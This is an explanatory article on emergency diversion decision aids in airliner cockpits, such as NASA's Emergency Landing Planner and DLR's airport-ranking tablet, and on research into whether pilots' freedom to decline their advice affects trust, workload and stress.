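# Cockpit decision aids that pilots can decline, and whether that freedom reduces stress

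## What cockpit decision aids do and how a pilot can refuse them

A cockpit decision aid gives a pilot information or advice for making a decision but does not carry the decision out. Weather displays, warning lights and lists of nearby airports are decision aids, and so are newer programs that recommend a specific airport for landing. Pilots can decline the advice, and one argument for leaving them that freedom is that it makes an emergency less stressful. Other cockpit systems act on the aircraft, some only with the pilot's agreement and some without it.

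### An engine failure with several airports in reach

When a twin-engined airliner loses an engine in cruise, the crew face a diversion, which means landing at an airport other than the planned destination. They might have four or five airports in reach. Flight planners name two alternates before departure in case weather or fuel rules out the destination, but if the failure happens halfway along the route, both may be too far away. Niermann, Küls and colleagues, in *Development of the Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant (EIAAA)*, cite estimates that 0.2 to 0.3 percent of flights in American and European airspace divert, and add that no official count exists.

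The US airline rules in eCFR's *Subpart T—Flight Operations* require the captain of such an aircraft to land at the "nearest suitable airport, in point of time". Suitability is harder to judge than flying time, because an aircraft with a failed engine tolerates less crosswind on landing, and an airport ten minutes away may have a strong wind across its only runway. The crew must also check runway length, approach equipment and the weather forecast, which reach the cockpit through separate systems. Gathering and weighing this information can take up to 20 minutes, according to Niermann and colleagues. At 450 knots, the aircraft covers 150 nautical miles (about 280 km) in that time, and an airport that was within reach at the start may no longer be. Their employer, the German Aerospace Center (DLR), has therefore built a prototype tablet application that gathers the information, ranks the three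 best airports and shows the reasons for the ranking.

Two pilots look at that screen. One flies and the other monitors, as eCFR requires of any pilot who sits at the controls without flying. Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz note in *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype* that two pilots are less prone than one to see only what they expect, or to fixate on one airport and overlook the rest. If the two disagree, the captain decides. eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, the basic American rule, makes the captain the "final authority" on the operation of the aircraft and allows departures from the flight rules as far as an emergency requires. These rules do not require a captain to choose the airport that a tablet ranks first.

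Many European crews make the decision with FOR-DEC, a routine whose letters stand for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. *Decision-Making Tools for Aeronautical Teams* (Soll, Proske and colleagues, 2016) traces it to a working group that Lufthansa set up with DLR in autumn 1992. After the engine failure, the crew first establish which systems they have lost, how much fuel remains and what the wind conditions are. They then list the airports they could use and weigh the risks and benefits of each. The hyphen stands for a deliberate pause, in which the pilots ask whether they have missed anything. They then decide, settle who does what, when and how, carry out the plan, and check whether everything is still in order. At a workshop that Soll and colleagues ran with specialists from aviation, medicine and other high-risk work, one group valued the hyphen because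 it separates the team's joint work from the captain's decision.

Paul and colleagues describe a DLR prototype, separate from the tablet application, that ranks airports. Its designers meant it mainly to support the first three steps of FOR-DEC (facts, options and risks). Other researchers had already interviewed flying experts, who wanted more help with FOR-DEC but insisted that the human crew make and carry out the final decision.

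Pilots know that FOR-DEC takes time. All 14 pilots who answered a questionnaire from Soll and colleagues had used it successfully, and most called it useful in complex situations that leave time to think. One gave the example of a fire on board, when the crew must land at the nearest possible airport and working through the steps would only make matters worse. The sample was small and came through personal contacts. Remarks by experienced pilots during simulator sessions had prompted the questionnaire, including the complaint that pilots use FOR-DEC more to justify a decision than to reach one. When the article appeared, nobody had tested whether FOR-DEC or any alternative method improves decisions on real flights.

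### From showing data to acting alone

The airport list is one of many designs. In 1992 the engineer Thomas Sheridan arranged automation on ten levels, from a human making all the decisions to a computer deciding and acting by itself. The NASA report *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) sets out his levels alongside later versions. Seven steps are enough to discuss refusal.

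| What the system does | Familiar example | How the pilot refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Shows data | A weather radar picture | There is no advice to refuse |
| Flags a problem | A low-fuel warning | Judges the warning false or minor and carries on |
| Lists options | A flight computer's page of nearby airports | Picks another airport, on the page or off it |
| Recommends one | The collision-avoidance call "climb, climb" | Flies a different path |
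| Acts after consent | A new route that a Boeing flight computer follows only once a pilot presses "execute" | Leaves the key alone |
| Acts unless stopped | An emergency landing system that starts itself when cabin pressure fails | Switches the system off |
| Acts with no veto | Airbus flight computers that keep the wing below its stalling angle, however hard the pilot pulls | Cannot, while the computers work normally |

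The systems in the first four rows are decision aids. Those from the fifth row on carry out the action themselves. Researchers call the fifth arrangement management by consent, because the automation acts only after the pilot agrees, and the sixth management by exception, because it acts unless the pilot objects.

Real products fit the scale loosely. For example, a list of options may be open or closed. Sheridan put a computer that offers some alternatives on his third level, near the manual end. The human-factors engineers Mica Endsley and David Kaber put a similar system on the seventh of their own ten levels, because the human must choose from its list. A pilot who can type in another airport has more freedom than one who must choose from a closed list, even if the two screens look alike. The DLR tablet application by Niermann and colleagues has an open list. Pilots can replace the third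 airport with one of their own and change the priority of the factors behind the ranking.

The wording of an alert also matters. "Climb, climb" is a recommendation in that the pilot still has to fly the climb, but it is phrased as an order, and airlines train crews to follow it at once. Mosier and colleagues class it as a command and place it above a display that offers a choice of actions. They also report a wider objection that scales of this kind divide the work between human and computer and neglect how the two might do it together. The scale is still useful here because it shows when a pilot can refuse.

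### Declining, withholding consent and overriding

Declining means refusing advice or a proposed action before anything has happened. For example, a captain declines a recommendation by passing over the first airport on the list. Withholding consent is a special case of declining, in which the system has an action ready and the pilot does not press the key that would start it. Overriding means stopping, reversing or overpowering something the automation is already doing.

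On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop with only its two pilots aboard, lost cabin pressure over Colorado while climbing through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. An emergency system made by the avionics company Garmin then engaged automatically, selected an airport near Denver, flew the aircraft there, made the radio calls and landed. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that this was the system's first activation in service and that neither pilot was incapacitated, although the system's automatic radio messages said they were.

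According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the system started as soon as the cabin altitude passed its limit, so the pilots had no proposal to decline. They could still override it but chose not to. The operator told AIN that they left the system engaged because of cloud, mountains, icing, the unknown cause of the pressure loss and the "binary (all-or-nothing)" design of the equipment. By that description, a pilot could not accept the system's choice of airport and refuse its choice of approach. The operator has an interest in defending its crew's choice, but its reasons are believable, because an override would have meant taking over by hand, in oxygen masks, in icing cloud above high ground.

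The arrangements also differ in what happens when a pilot does not respond. If the pilot is too busy to answer a recommendation or a request for consent, the aircraft continues doing what it was doing. Under management by exception, the automation goes ahead unless the pilot intervenes. This is useful if the pilot has passed out, but less useful if the pilot is awake and objects but has not yet been able to stop it.

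### The right to refuse and the ability to refuse

A captain has the same authority to refuse advice with two minutes to spare as with an hour, but with two minutes it is harder to use. To refuse advice sensibly, the captain needs time to examine it, information to judge it by, and an alternative.

Paul and colleagues gave their 14 pilots two failures that were serious but not urgent, a jammed rudder and the loss of one of three hydraulic systems. They deliberately avoided urgent failures, which usually bring an instruction to land as soon as possible, because they expected pilots would then take the next suitable airport without making much use of the aid. If they were right, pilots in the most urgent emergencies have little time to consider a ranked list, let alone question it.

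The jammed rudder cut the permitted crosswind on landing to 15 knots. A pilot who knows that limit and can see the forecast wind can check whether a proposed runway makes sense. The prototype helped by colouring unsuitable runways red and giving the reason when the pointer rested on them. If it had given only a ranking, a pilot who disagreed would have had little more than a hunch to go on.

Having no alternative can be just as disabling. On 12 July 2000, the landing gear of Hapag-Lloyd flight 3378 from Crete to Hannover would not retract after take-off, and the aircraft burned fuel far faster than planned. The crew decided to divert to Vienna. They passed other airports on the way and kept to the plan even after the first officer calculated that they had less fuel than expected. The aircraft ran out of fuel, and the captain glided it to the ground 600 metres short of the runway. A few people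 suffered minor injuries. Soll and colleagues quote the Austrian accident report, which lists "a lack of developing alternative strategies" for the fuel problem among the causes. The captain was free to land sooner, but the crew had not worked out a second plan.

The pilots of Qantas flight 32 stopped following their display's instructions partway through an emergency. On 4 November 2010, an engine of their Airbus A380 broke apart after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged many other systems. The aircraft's monitoring display produced alert after alert, each with actions for the crew to carry out. The pilots worked through them for much of the more than 90 minutes before landing, often repeating the same actions, while a fuel leak made the aircraft increasingly unbalanced. Eventually they set the list aside and asked what on the aircraft still worked. Mosier and colleagues, drawing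 on what the crew told Australian investigators, judge that only this change of approach allowed the pilots to form a workable plan for landing. The crew could refuse the instructions because the aircraft stayed in the air long enough for them to doubt the list, and because they had another way to approach the problem.

### Workload and stress

Workload is how much of a pilot's mental capacity the current tasks use. Stress is the mental and bodily response to demands that a person judges threatening or hard to meet. Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. The three influence one another, and people who praise a decision aid often confuse them.

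A pilot's workload and stress can move in opposite directions, because stress also depends on the threat the pilot perceives. After the pressure loss over Colorado, the automation flew the King Air, chose its airport and sent radio messages to the tower, which left the two pilots with far fewer tasks than if they had flown by hand. They were also in icing cloud over mountains, with a fault they could not explain, while the aircraft broadcast to everyone on the frequency that they were incapacitated. Nobody measured their stress, but it could plausibly have risen while their workload fell.

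Mosier and colleagues observe that increasingly autonomous systems have reduced crews' workload, but sometimes also their understanding of what the aircraft is doing.

*Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers who helped build several of the systems it covers, treats workload and stress as separate design targets. One assistant it describes, FOCUS, pulses the cockpit lighting to calm the pilot by guiding them into a slow ten-second breathing cycle, but it takes over none of the pilot's tasks. Another, HARVIS, suggests a go-around (breaking off the landing and climbing away) when the approach drifts outside safe limits. When seven professional pilots flew with it in a simulator, their go-around decisions became more accurate and timely, but their overall workload did not fall significantly. Advice can evidently improve decisions without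 reducing workload, so a drop in workload is a poor measure of a decision aid's other possible benefits.

We therefore need evidence about stress itself to tell whether the freedom to refuse reduces it. Whether that freedom makes flight safer is a separate question. Pilots sometimes follow automated advice they would do better to refuse, which researchers call overreliance, and sometimes refuse advice they would do better to follow, which is underreliance. A captain might feel much calmer after turning down the first airport on the list, even if it was the best option.

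## Ranked lists of airports in an emergency

NASA's Emergency Landing Planner ranks runways for the crew of a damaged aircraft and leaves the choice to them. *An Emergency Landing Planner for Damaged Aircraft*, by its designers Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues, begins with United Airlines flight 232. On 19 July 1989, the DC-10 was flying from Denver to Chicago when its rear engine broke apart and debris cut the hydraulic lines that powered the control surfaces. The pilots steered with the thrust of the two remaining engines and crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, where 185 of the 296 people on board survived. Right turns were easier than left turns, so distance alone was a poor guide to which airports the crew could reach.

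Accidents like this one prompted work on adaptive controllers, software that moves whatever control surfaces still work so that the aircraft responds to the pilot's stick. Once the aircraft is flyable again, the planner helps the crew find somewhere to land.

### How the planner builds its list

The planner needs the speeds, bank angles, rates of climb and descent, and altitudes at which the pilots can still control the damaged aircraft. Engineers can work out these limits beforehand for an engine failure or a failed control surface. The effects of arbitrary damage, such as a torn wing, are much harder to predict. In *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment*, Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues call complete knowledge of the limits the biggest assumption behind the work. The other inputs are weather, terrain, runway and airport data, and the population under each approach path.

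To find routes, the program scatters 1,000 points through the surrounding airspace and links each to its 100 nearest neighbours, which gives 100,000 short legs. It assigns each leg a probability that the aircraft will get through under control, and multiplies the probabilities along a route. It searches with A*, a standard method that extends the most promising route first. *Demonstration of the Emergency Landing Planner*, by Kurklu, Meuleau and colleagues, explains that the program scores a partial route by multiplying the chance of success so far by the chance of a direct, storm-free flight to the runway and a successful landing there. Its estimate for the rest of the flight is never too low, so the search can drop a poor route early without losing the best one in the network. The list is ready in under six seconds, and the program can recalculate it as the aircraft moves or the weather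 changes.

The risk estimates come from simple formulas. For a leg of D nautical miles through weather of severity S, from 1 (light) to 5 (extreme), the chance of keeping control is:

P = (p × 0.9ˢ)ᴰ

Here p is the chance, per mile, of keeping control in clear air. For an undamaged airliner p is about 1, so the chance of keeping control through one mile of extreme weather is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and through two miles it is 0.35. Meuleau and colleagues conceded that 0.59 might be too low but wanted to steer routes away from storms. They also applied a factor of 0.99 per mile to account for the chance that the damage gets worse, which favours nearer airports, and reduced the estimate further for every turn.

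The planner converts these chances into expected deaths. If 150 people are on board and a route has a 0.9 chance of success, the route contributes 150 × (1 − 0.9) = 15 expected deaths. Low cloud, poor visibility, weak emergency services and people living under the approach path all raise the total. The rule of thumb for runway length is 40 feet for each knot of ground speed at touchdown. A damaged aircraft that must land at 180 knots needs 7,200 feet in still air but only 6,000 feet into a 30-knot headwind. A short runway facing the wind can therefore rank above a long one with a crosswind.

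The list ranks airports from the fewest expected deaths to the most. The designers regarded the totals as a rough way to order the airports and did not intend to show those totals to pilots.

The crew open the list on the keypad and screen where they normally enter routes. Each page shows up to five options, with the airport, runway, runway length, distance and direction. Two-letter codes mark the main risks, such as CE for a cloud ceiling close to the permitted minimum. One button previews an option's route as a dashed white line on the map, and another shows the airport's runways and current weather. The aircraft keeps to its existing route until a pilot presses "execute", so this last step is management by consent. Pilots can also page down to lower-ranked options, edit the proposed route as they would any other, or ignore the list and choose an airport themselves.

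### Five crews in a full-motion simulator

In 2010, five crews of current or recently retired airline pilots used the planner in a NASA simulator that moves like a real aircraft. Meuleau and colleagues gave each crew 16 runs over two days, with damage to the left wing, vertical stabilizer or horizontal stabilizer, in mild or severe weather. One to three minutes into a run, an alarm alerted the crew to the damage. The crew then chose an airport and, in most runs, flew on until they landed or lost control.

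For comparison, the crews flew some runs with a plain list of nearby airports grouped by runway length. On other runs, they had an intermediate aid that ranked the airports by risk but did not account for weather along the way or draw a route.

In mild weather the planner made no measurable difference, because a large airport nearby was usually the best choice and the crews found it without help. In severe weather they generally decided faster with the planner. In a few especially difficult cases, crews took four to five minutes with the planner and more than 20 with the plain list. The severity of the damage did not affect the planner's advantage, perhaps because the adaptive controller kept the aircraft steady enough for the pilots to study their options. The researchers described many of their results as anecdotal, because there were only about 80 runs, the pilots were tired and the scenarios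 grew familiar.

Several crews rejected the planner's ranking and chose Colorado Springs, which had a 13,000-foot runway. The planner had ranked it low because of blowing snow, one-mile visibility and a strong crosswind, and almost all of the crews who went there lost control and crashed. Crews who chose the top-ranked option generally landed safely. It had only 7,000 feet of runway, but good visibility and a strong headwind. The study does not report how many crews were in either group.

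The pilots also noticed things that the planner had missed. They considered rough terrain near the approach path, which the risk model left out, and preferred gentler turns and a longer straight run to the runway. The researchers accepted these points and concluded that the model also needed heavier penalties for crosswinds after rudder damage. In hindsight, they would have improved the risk model by having pilots fly many approaches with damaged aircraft before testing the model as an adviser.

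The pilots preferred the planner even in mild weather and felt it reduced their workload. One captain of more than twenty years wrote that it "alleviates the uncertainty about finding a suitable landing site". This is close to a remark about stress, but the captain was praising the advice and did not mention the freedom to decline it.

### Pilots who wanted to know why

NASA later moved the planner to a ground station as part of research into airliners with one pilot on board and a helper on the ground. In *Evaluation of a recommender system for single pilot operations* (Dao, Koltai and colleagues, 2015), 35 airline pilots played the helper. The station's larger screen had room for a map and for fuller explanations than two-letter codes.

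More than 80 percent of the pilots looked at one or more other airports or runways before accepting the top recommendation, though 43 percent of those looked at only one. In 73 percent of trials, pilots said they understood why the planner ranked its top recommendation first. In 60 percent, they agreed or strongly agreed that the planner made the emergency easier to handle.

The pilots sounded less satisfied in their comments afterwards. One wrote, "No clue why the recommendations were picked." Another complained that the planner had passed over the closest airport without giving a reason. Pilots learn to look for the nearest suitable airport, so they are likely to doubt a ranking that skips it without explanation, even if the reason is good.

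Dao and colleagues took the limited checking as a sign of reasonable trust. However, the script required the crew to take the top recommendation in the end, so further checking could not have changed where the aircraft landed. For the same reason, the study cannot show how often pilots would have declined the advice.

### What explanation changed

Two later NASA experiments varied the amount of explanation. The earlier one, *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014), gave 12 commercial pilots six diversion problems around Denver, on slides and without a time limit. In some problems the pilots saw only the facts about each airport. In others they also saw the percentage chance of completing the approach and landing at the first attempt, the kind of number that the planner's designers had meant to keep off the screen. The fullest version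 showed both this percentage and reasons in words, such as a crosswind too high for a safe landing.

The pilots' trust rose with the level of explanation, and the difference was statistically significant between the bare facts and the fullest version, but not between neighbouring levels. Their ratings of each airport's safety also moved closer to the planner's. Their rankings of the airports seemed to do so too, but the rise in average correlation, from 0.34 without explanation to 0.58 with reasons, was not significant. Explanation had no significant effect on workload or on the pilots' confidence in their own choices. All 12 pilots preferred the version with reasons.

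In half of the problems, the pilots had information that the planner lacked, such as a passenger's medical emergency. They rightly departed from its ranking more often in these problems, where the correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.67 when both had the same information. But the correlation in these problems was 0.42 when pilots saw the fullest explanation and 0.20 when they saw only the bare facts. The difference could be due to chance, but Ho and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have been too convincing.

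The other experiment used the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner (ACFP), a later aid for ground operators that builds on the same risk calculations. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues had 12 airline pilots divert six aircraft in each of six scenarios, under time pressure. For three aircraft in each scenario, the best available runway offered at least an 80 percent chance of landing at the first attempt. For the other three, the best chance was between 40 and 65 percent. The levels of explanation were the same as before, and the pilots could choose any airport.

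| What the pilots did | Without explanation | With a success percentage, with or without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the weather or charts behind the advice, low-risk aircraft | 62% | 28–34% |
| Checked the weather or charts behind the advice, high-risk aircraft | 65% | 41–44% |
| Looked at other airports, low-risk aircraft | 74% | 37–38% |
| Looked at other airports, high-risk aircraft | 73% | 76–78% |

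Trust again rose with explanation, and pilots checked the underlying data significantly less. They also looked at fewer alternatives when the percentage was good, but kept searching when it was poor, even though the ACFP had already found the option it rated best. Adding reasons to the percentage made no significant difference to how much pilots checked the data or looked at alternatives.

Pilots followed the recommendation in 73 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the condition, and less often for the high-risk aircraft. The paper's abstract reports that explanation affected whether pilots accepted the recommendation, but the statistical test showed no significant effect. Many pilots accepted every recommendation, so an effect would have been hard to detect.

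In this experiment, explanation mainly affected how hard pilots looked before deciding. When the percentage was poor, they kept looking at alternatives, which is useful to a pilot who may need to refuse the recommendation. A good percentage saved them effort, but it would do so even if the calculation were wrong. Sadler and colleagues never gave the pilots a recommendation that was worse than the alternatives by the ACFP's measure, so the results don't show whether explanation helps pilots catch bad advice.

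### DLR's airport advisers

The German Aerospace Center's prototypes deal with the same choice in aircraft that are mostly less badly damaged. The program that Paul and colleagues showed to 14 pilots ranks airports by five criteria: distance, fuel on arrival, spare runway after stopping, crosswind and forecast storm cloud. It uses a method called TOPSIS, which defines a perfect airport with the best value on every criterion and a worst airport with the poorest. An airport ranks higher the closer it is to the perfect one and the further it is from the worst.

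The ranking weights all five criteria equally, so crosswind counts for one fifth even after a rudder jam, when it may matter far more than distance. The pilot can compensate with filters that remove runways where the crosswind would exceed a chosen limit or the fuel reserve would fall below a chosen minimum.

The pilots liked most of the features. Eleven of the 14 rated the support favourably in the hydraulic-failure scenario, but 13 said that the filter for airline airports did not cover what airlines need. Suggested additions included maintenance, medical care and ground handling. The pilots found the bar charts for comparing airports less helpful and harder to use. The study took place by video link, so they could not operate the program themselves. In later simulator trials, seven two-pilot crews used an airport app from the same project. DLR's *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent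 Cockpit* (2025) reports that all of them found it very useful. This is encouraging, but DLR also built the app.

DLR's tablet application, the one with the replaceable third airport, is more elaborate. Niermann and colleagues describe 16 categories of information, from runway data to airline rules, and four modes that change how much each category counts. The general mode runs throughout the flight. In medical mode, flight time and weather count most, and the program also accounts for the journey from the airport to a hospital. Technical mode gives priority to suitable approach equipment, short flight time and large runways. "Land ASAP" mode gives most weight to the weather on arrival, the time to touchdown and the available approaches.

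The crew currently select the mode by hand. This adds work in an emergency, but it lets them supply the kind of fact that NASA's planner lacked in the medical problem. The application does not yet read the aircraft's technical condition automatically, so the crew must still watch for restrictions that the ranking does not account for.

The ranking also favours airports ahead of the aircraft, partly because the aircraft keeps flying forward while the crew decide and partly because pilots accept such airports more readily. Niermann and colleagues acknowledge, however, that people tend to overlook good options behind them. Pilots may accept a list that follows this preference more readily, but the list may not correct that mistake.

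Eighteen airline pilots evaluated the screen design in workshops. The paper's abstract reports a significant reduction in mental load, but the paper contains no measurements of it. In 2025, DLR began a project called Hawkeye to bring the application close to operational use and begin introducing it to the market. DLR exhibited the application at the ILA air show in Berlin in 2026.

DLR also uses airport selection to study artificial intelligence in the cockpit, through its Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS). *Navigating Decisions in the Cockpit* (Djartov and Würfel, 2025) reports that pilots who tried IPAS valued its wider analysis of options and the structure it gave their decision. *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance* (Ternus, 2026) compared two versions of the IPAS screen with different amounts of explanation. More explanation did not necessarily raise trust,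 but it helped pilots judge whether their trust was appropriate. For a pilot who may need to decline the system's advice, that is more useful than the higher trust scores in the NASA experiments.

### Readable rules against a neural network

A system that learns from examples may rank airports well even if no one can read its reasoning. Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov (2026), in *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions*, tested how much less accurate a readable system is. They started from a survey in which 46 participants ranked three airports in each of 12 scenarios. The descriptions covered seven factors, including crosswind, tailwind, remaining fuel and spare landing distance. The researchers then recombined the airports into 7,140 scenarios and trained three programs to predict the preferred airport in each.

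A program that used simple threshold rules was right 78.3 percent of the time. A pilot can directly read a rule such as "choose this airport if the crosswind is below one value and the spare runway is above another." A small neural network, whose reasoning is hidden in thousands of numerical weights, was right 82.2 percent of the time. The best program, at 86.3 percent, also used rules, but each rule was an ellipsoid, a curved boundary defined by all 21 input values at once.

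Quintero Guzman and colleagues conclude that the ellipsoid rules offer the best balance of accuracy and transparency, but concede that such rules are difficult to interpret. A pilot could hardly check a curved surface in 21 dimensions during an emergency, so the relevant comparison for the cockpit is between the neural network and the threshold rules, which are more readable but about four percentage points less accurate.

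Even those percentages need careful interpretation. The twelve original scenarios had three airports each, and 7,140 is the number of trios that can be formed from those 36 airports. No pilot ranked the new trios. Instead, a formula scored them by their similarity to the original scenarios, so the programs were largely learning to reproduce the formula. The survey also recorded what pilots prefer, which may differ from what is safe. For example, spare landing distance was among the most influential factors, but the crews who crashed at Colorado Springs had been drawn there by a long runway.

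### What makes a list practical to refuse

A pilot who turns down the first airport needs another that is still within reach. In one of the NASA simulator runs, the planner's route at the moment of damage began with a right turn. By the time the crew had decided, the damaged left wing made that turn impractical, and the planner was showing a different route to the same runway. A list that wasn't updated after the alarm would have been out of date. DLR's tablet application updates its list of three airports throughout the flight, and coloured rings around the airports show how far apart their ratings are. If the rings are nearly equal, the crew can see that the program rates the second airport almost as highly as the first.

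The reasons for a ranking help most when they show how the airports differ. The tablet's comparison mode greys out whatever the three airports have in common and moves it to the bottom of the table. If two airports have equally long runways and only one has a thunderstorm nearby, the crew can go straight to comparing the weather. They can also check the source and age of each piece of information, so a captain who has just heard a newer weather report has a specific reason to reject the ranking.

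Pilots need to be able to inspect the ranking criteria, because a recommendation can meet those criteria and still be wrong for the situation. After the 35 pilots complained, NASA's designers planned controls that let operators set the weight of risk, distance, fuel, time, medical facilities and convenience. *Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task* describes a version of the ACFP built around two-way communication, visible reasoning and an interface that the operator directs. In related work, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues found that participants preferred such displays and reported that the displays reduced the necessary workload.

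Ignoring the list should also take the pilot no extra effort. With NASA's cockpit version, a crew who dislike every option do not press "execute", and they can enter another airport on the same keypad without first dismissing a warning or giving a reason. Comparing airports still takes time, and the aircraft keeps flying meanwhile. Crews can do some of that work before an emergency, because DLR's general mode lets them compare the program's three choices with their own on an ordinary flight, when a disagreement has no consequences and they have time to find out which choice was right.

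## Recommendations compared with continuous information

A recommendation can influence pilots even when they are free to decline it. Suppose a crew lose an engine and their tablet puts one airport at the top of its list. They check that airport's weather and runway, find nothing wrong and go there. They could have chosen another airport, but they never looked at one. Researchers call this backward reasoning, which means starting from the machine's answer and checking it. In forward reasoning, pilots start from the facts, such as the wind, the fuel and the state of the aircraft, and work towards their own answer.

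Starting from a recommendation and checking it often leads to the same airport as starting from the facts, and it can be quicker. The difference matters when the program lacks a relevant fact. A pilot who checks the recommended airport will probably look at its weather and runway length, which the program has already taken into account. If the problem is something else, such as a queue of aircraft waiting to land, the pilot will miss it unless they happen to think of traffic. The FOR-DEC procedure guards against this by having pilots review facts and options before they decide, whereas a tablet that opens with a ranked list shows them an answer first.

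A screen without recommendations can also steer pilots' choices. The order of the table determines which airport they see first, and a red cell makes an airport look worse than a plain one. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of screen with 32 professional pilots. Other researchers had been studying the problem since the 1990s, at first with pilots planning routes around storms.

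### Storm routes and icing displays

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots a computer that helped them change a route in flight. Ten pilots could only sketch a route by clicking from one navigation point to the next, and the computer calculated the fuel, times and altitudes. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and request the shortest route within them. For the last ten, the computer also suggested a route automatically. All 30 could sketch and choose any route.

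The program treated weather forecasts as certain, so on a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio it suggested a route between two severe thunderstorms that might merge. One of the ten pilots with only the sketching tool chose that route, compared with three of the ten who could ask for suggestions and four of the ten who received one automatically. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance. However, the pilots thought aloud, and their comments show how some of them went wrong.

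Nine of the ten pilots who received the suggestion automatically worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five and three in the other groups, so they had not accepted it blindly. Several considered a detour to the west but rejected it only because moderate turbulence was forecast for the last third of the flight. They had no third plan, so they went back to the computer's route without asking what would happen if the forecast for that route was wrong. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

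Layton and colleagues therefore thought "overreliance" was too shallow an explanation. The word describes the outcome but does not show a designer what caused it. In another case, they could trace the cause to the screen. Pilots who sketched their own route had to zoom in to choose each leg, saw how close the next leg came to a storm, and wondered whether the storm might move. Six of the ten took a wider detour. In each of the other two groups, nine of ten took the computer's tighter route, usually after viewing it on a map of the whole country. Both routes were acceptable, but only the pilots who sketched had looked closely at the risk.

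Sketching also had drawbacks. In a third case, four of the ten pilots with only the sketching tool flew south around a storm, into headwinds that added about eight minutes and 3 percent more fuel. Three pilots in that group had never opened the wind map. Of the 20 pilots who could get routes from the computer, 19 took the better route, to the north. In *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) describe keeping a person "in the loop" as the usual remedy for programs that fail in situations their designers did not foresee. But the pilot who sketched a route between the two thunderstorms chose badly even though he was fully in the loop and had received no bad advice.

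Other early experiments gave people aids that were sometimes wrong. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a test by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which 80 students used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The students with the aid had a far lower response rate than those who used flight instruments alone. Students lack a pilot's training in cross-checking instruments, so this result is weak evidence about airline crews.

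Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested 27 pilots on simulated approaches during which the aircraft picked up ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that showed what to do about it. Accurate information from either display helped. When the information was wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display. The status display may have done less harm because pilots who receive a description must still work out what to do, which gives them another chance to notice an error.

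### Ranked suggestions or quiet hints

Zhang, Storath and colleagues asked eight experienced pilots which kind of help they would want for a diversion (*Resilience Through Appropriation*, 2023). They showed the pilots two mock-ups for a flight on which a passenger has a heart attack. One ranked the airports by criteria the pilot had set. The other listed nearby airports throughout the flight, without ranking them, and marked points that needed attention, such as a storm on the way or an unreliable helicopter service.

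In an early report on this work, *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded that pilots seemed to prefer the unobtrusive hints. But in the full count, five pilots preferred the ranked suggestions and two preferred the hints, largely because the ranked version's layout was less cluttered and made good options easier to spot. Four pilots saw no great difference in what the two versions did, and five would have liked a combination. The pilots only watched a demonstration, so they were judging how the aids looked more than how they would work in use.

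The pilots' accounts of real diversions help explain why hints might be useful. Pilots keep a plan B ready during the cruise and check from time to time that it still holds. One said, "I don't like to wait with my planning until the emergency occurs." A screen that always shows the state of nearby airports supports this habit and, like DLR's general mode, gives pilots practice with the aid. Diversions themselves may offer little practice, as one pilot had experienced only four or five in twelve years.

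The pilots were less willing to judge the aid's reliability during an emergency. Seven of the eight insisted that they must be able to depend on it. When interviewers suggested that it might be missing information, one pilot replied that checking for this would take more effort than making the decision unaided. Yet six said they would double-check its output, and five said they would form their own view first. Zhang, Storath and colleagues explain this apparent contradiction by suggesting that pilots want to fit the aid into their own reasoning but do not want inspecting it to be their main task. If they are right, pilots will make little use of the freedom to decline the aid when doing so depends on auditing it during an emergency.

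One of the eight had been flying to Hamburg when he had to land elsewhere. Hanover was his planned alternate, but he expected much of the Hamburg traffic to go there too. He might then have had to circle until he had only enough fuel left for Hanover. He landed at an airport along the route instead. The researchers used his experience as the hardest scenario in their experiment.

### How the experimental aid scored airports

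The aid in the 2024 experiment ran on a tablet and gave each airport a score:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is a subscore for one criterion, such as crosswind, and each w is that criterion's weight. Missing the required limit lowers the subscore more than beating it by the same amount raises it. Zhang and colleagues set the weights by hand and used no machine learning. With so many criteria, a pilot would still have found it hard to work out exactly why one airport came first.

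Suppose a pilot is comparing two invented airports, Alder and Birch, and edits a criterion. There are three criteria, each with a weight of 1. Each subscore is the airport's margin divided by the limit, and a shortfall counts triple.

| Criterion | Alder | Subscore | Birch | Subscore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time, at most 40 minutes | 24 minutes | +0.40 | 36 minutes | +0.10 |
| Crosswind, at most 15 knots | 18 knots | −0.60 | 12 knots | +0.20 |
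| Spare runway, at least 500 metres | 700 metres | +0.40 | 600 metres | +0.20 |
| **Total** | | **0.20** | | **0.50** |

Alder's crosswind is 3 knots over the limit, a shortfall of 3/15, or 0.20. Tripling this gives −0.60, so Birch comes first. Without the tripling, Alder would have won by 0.60 to 0.50.

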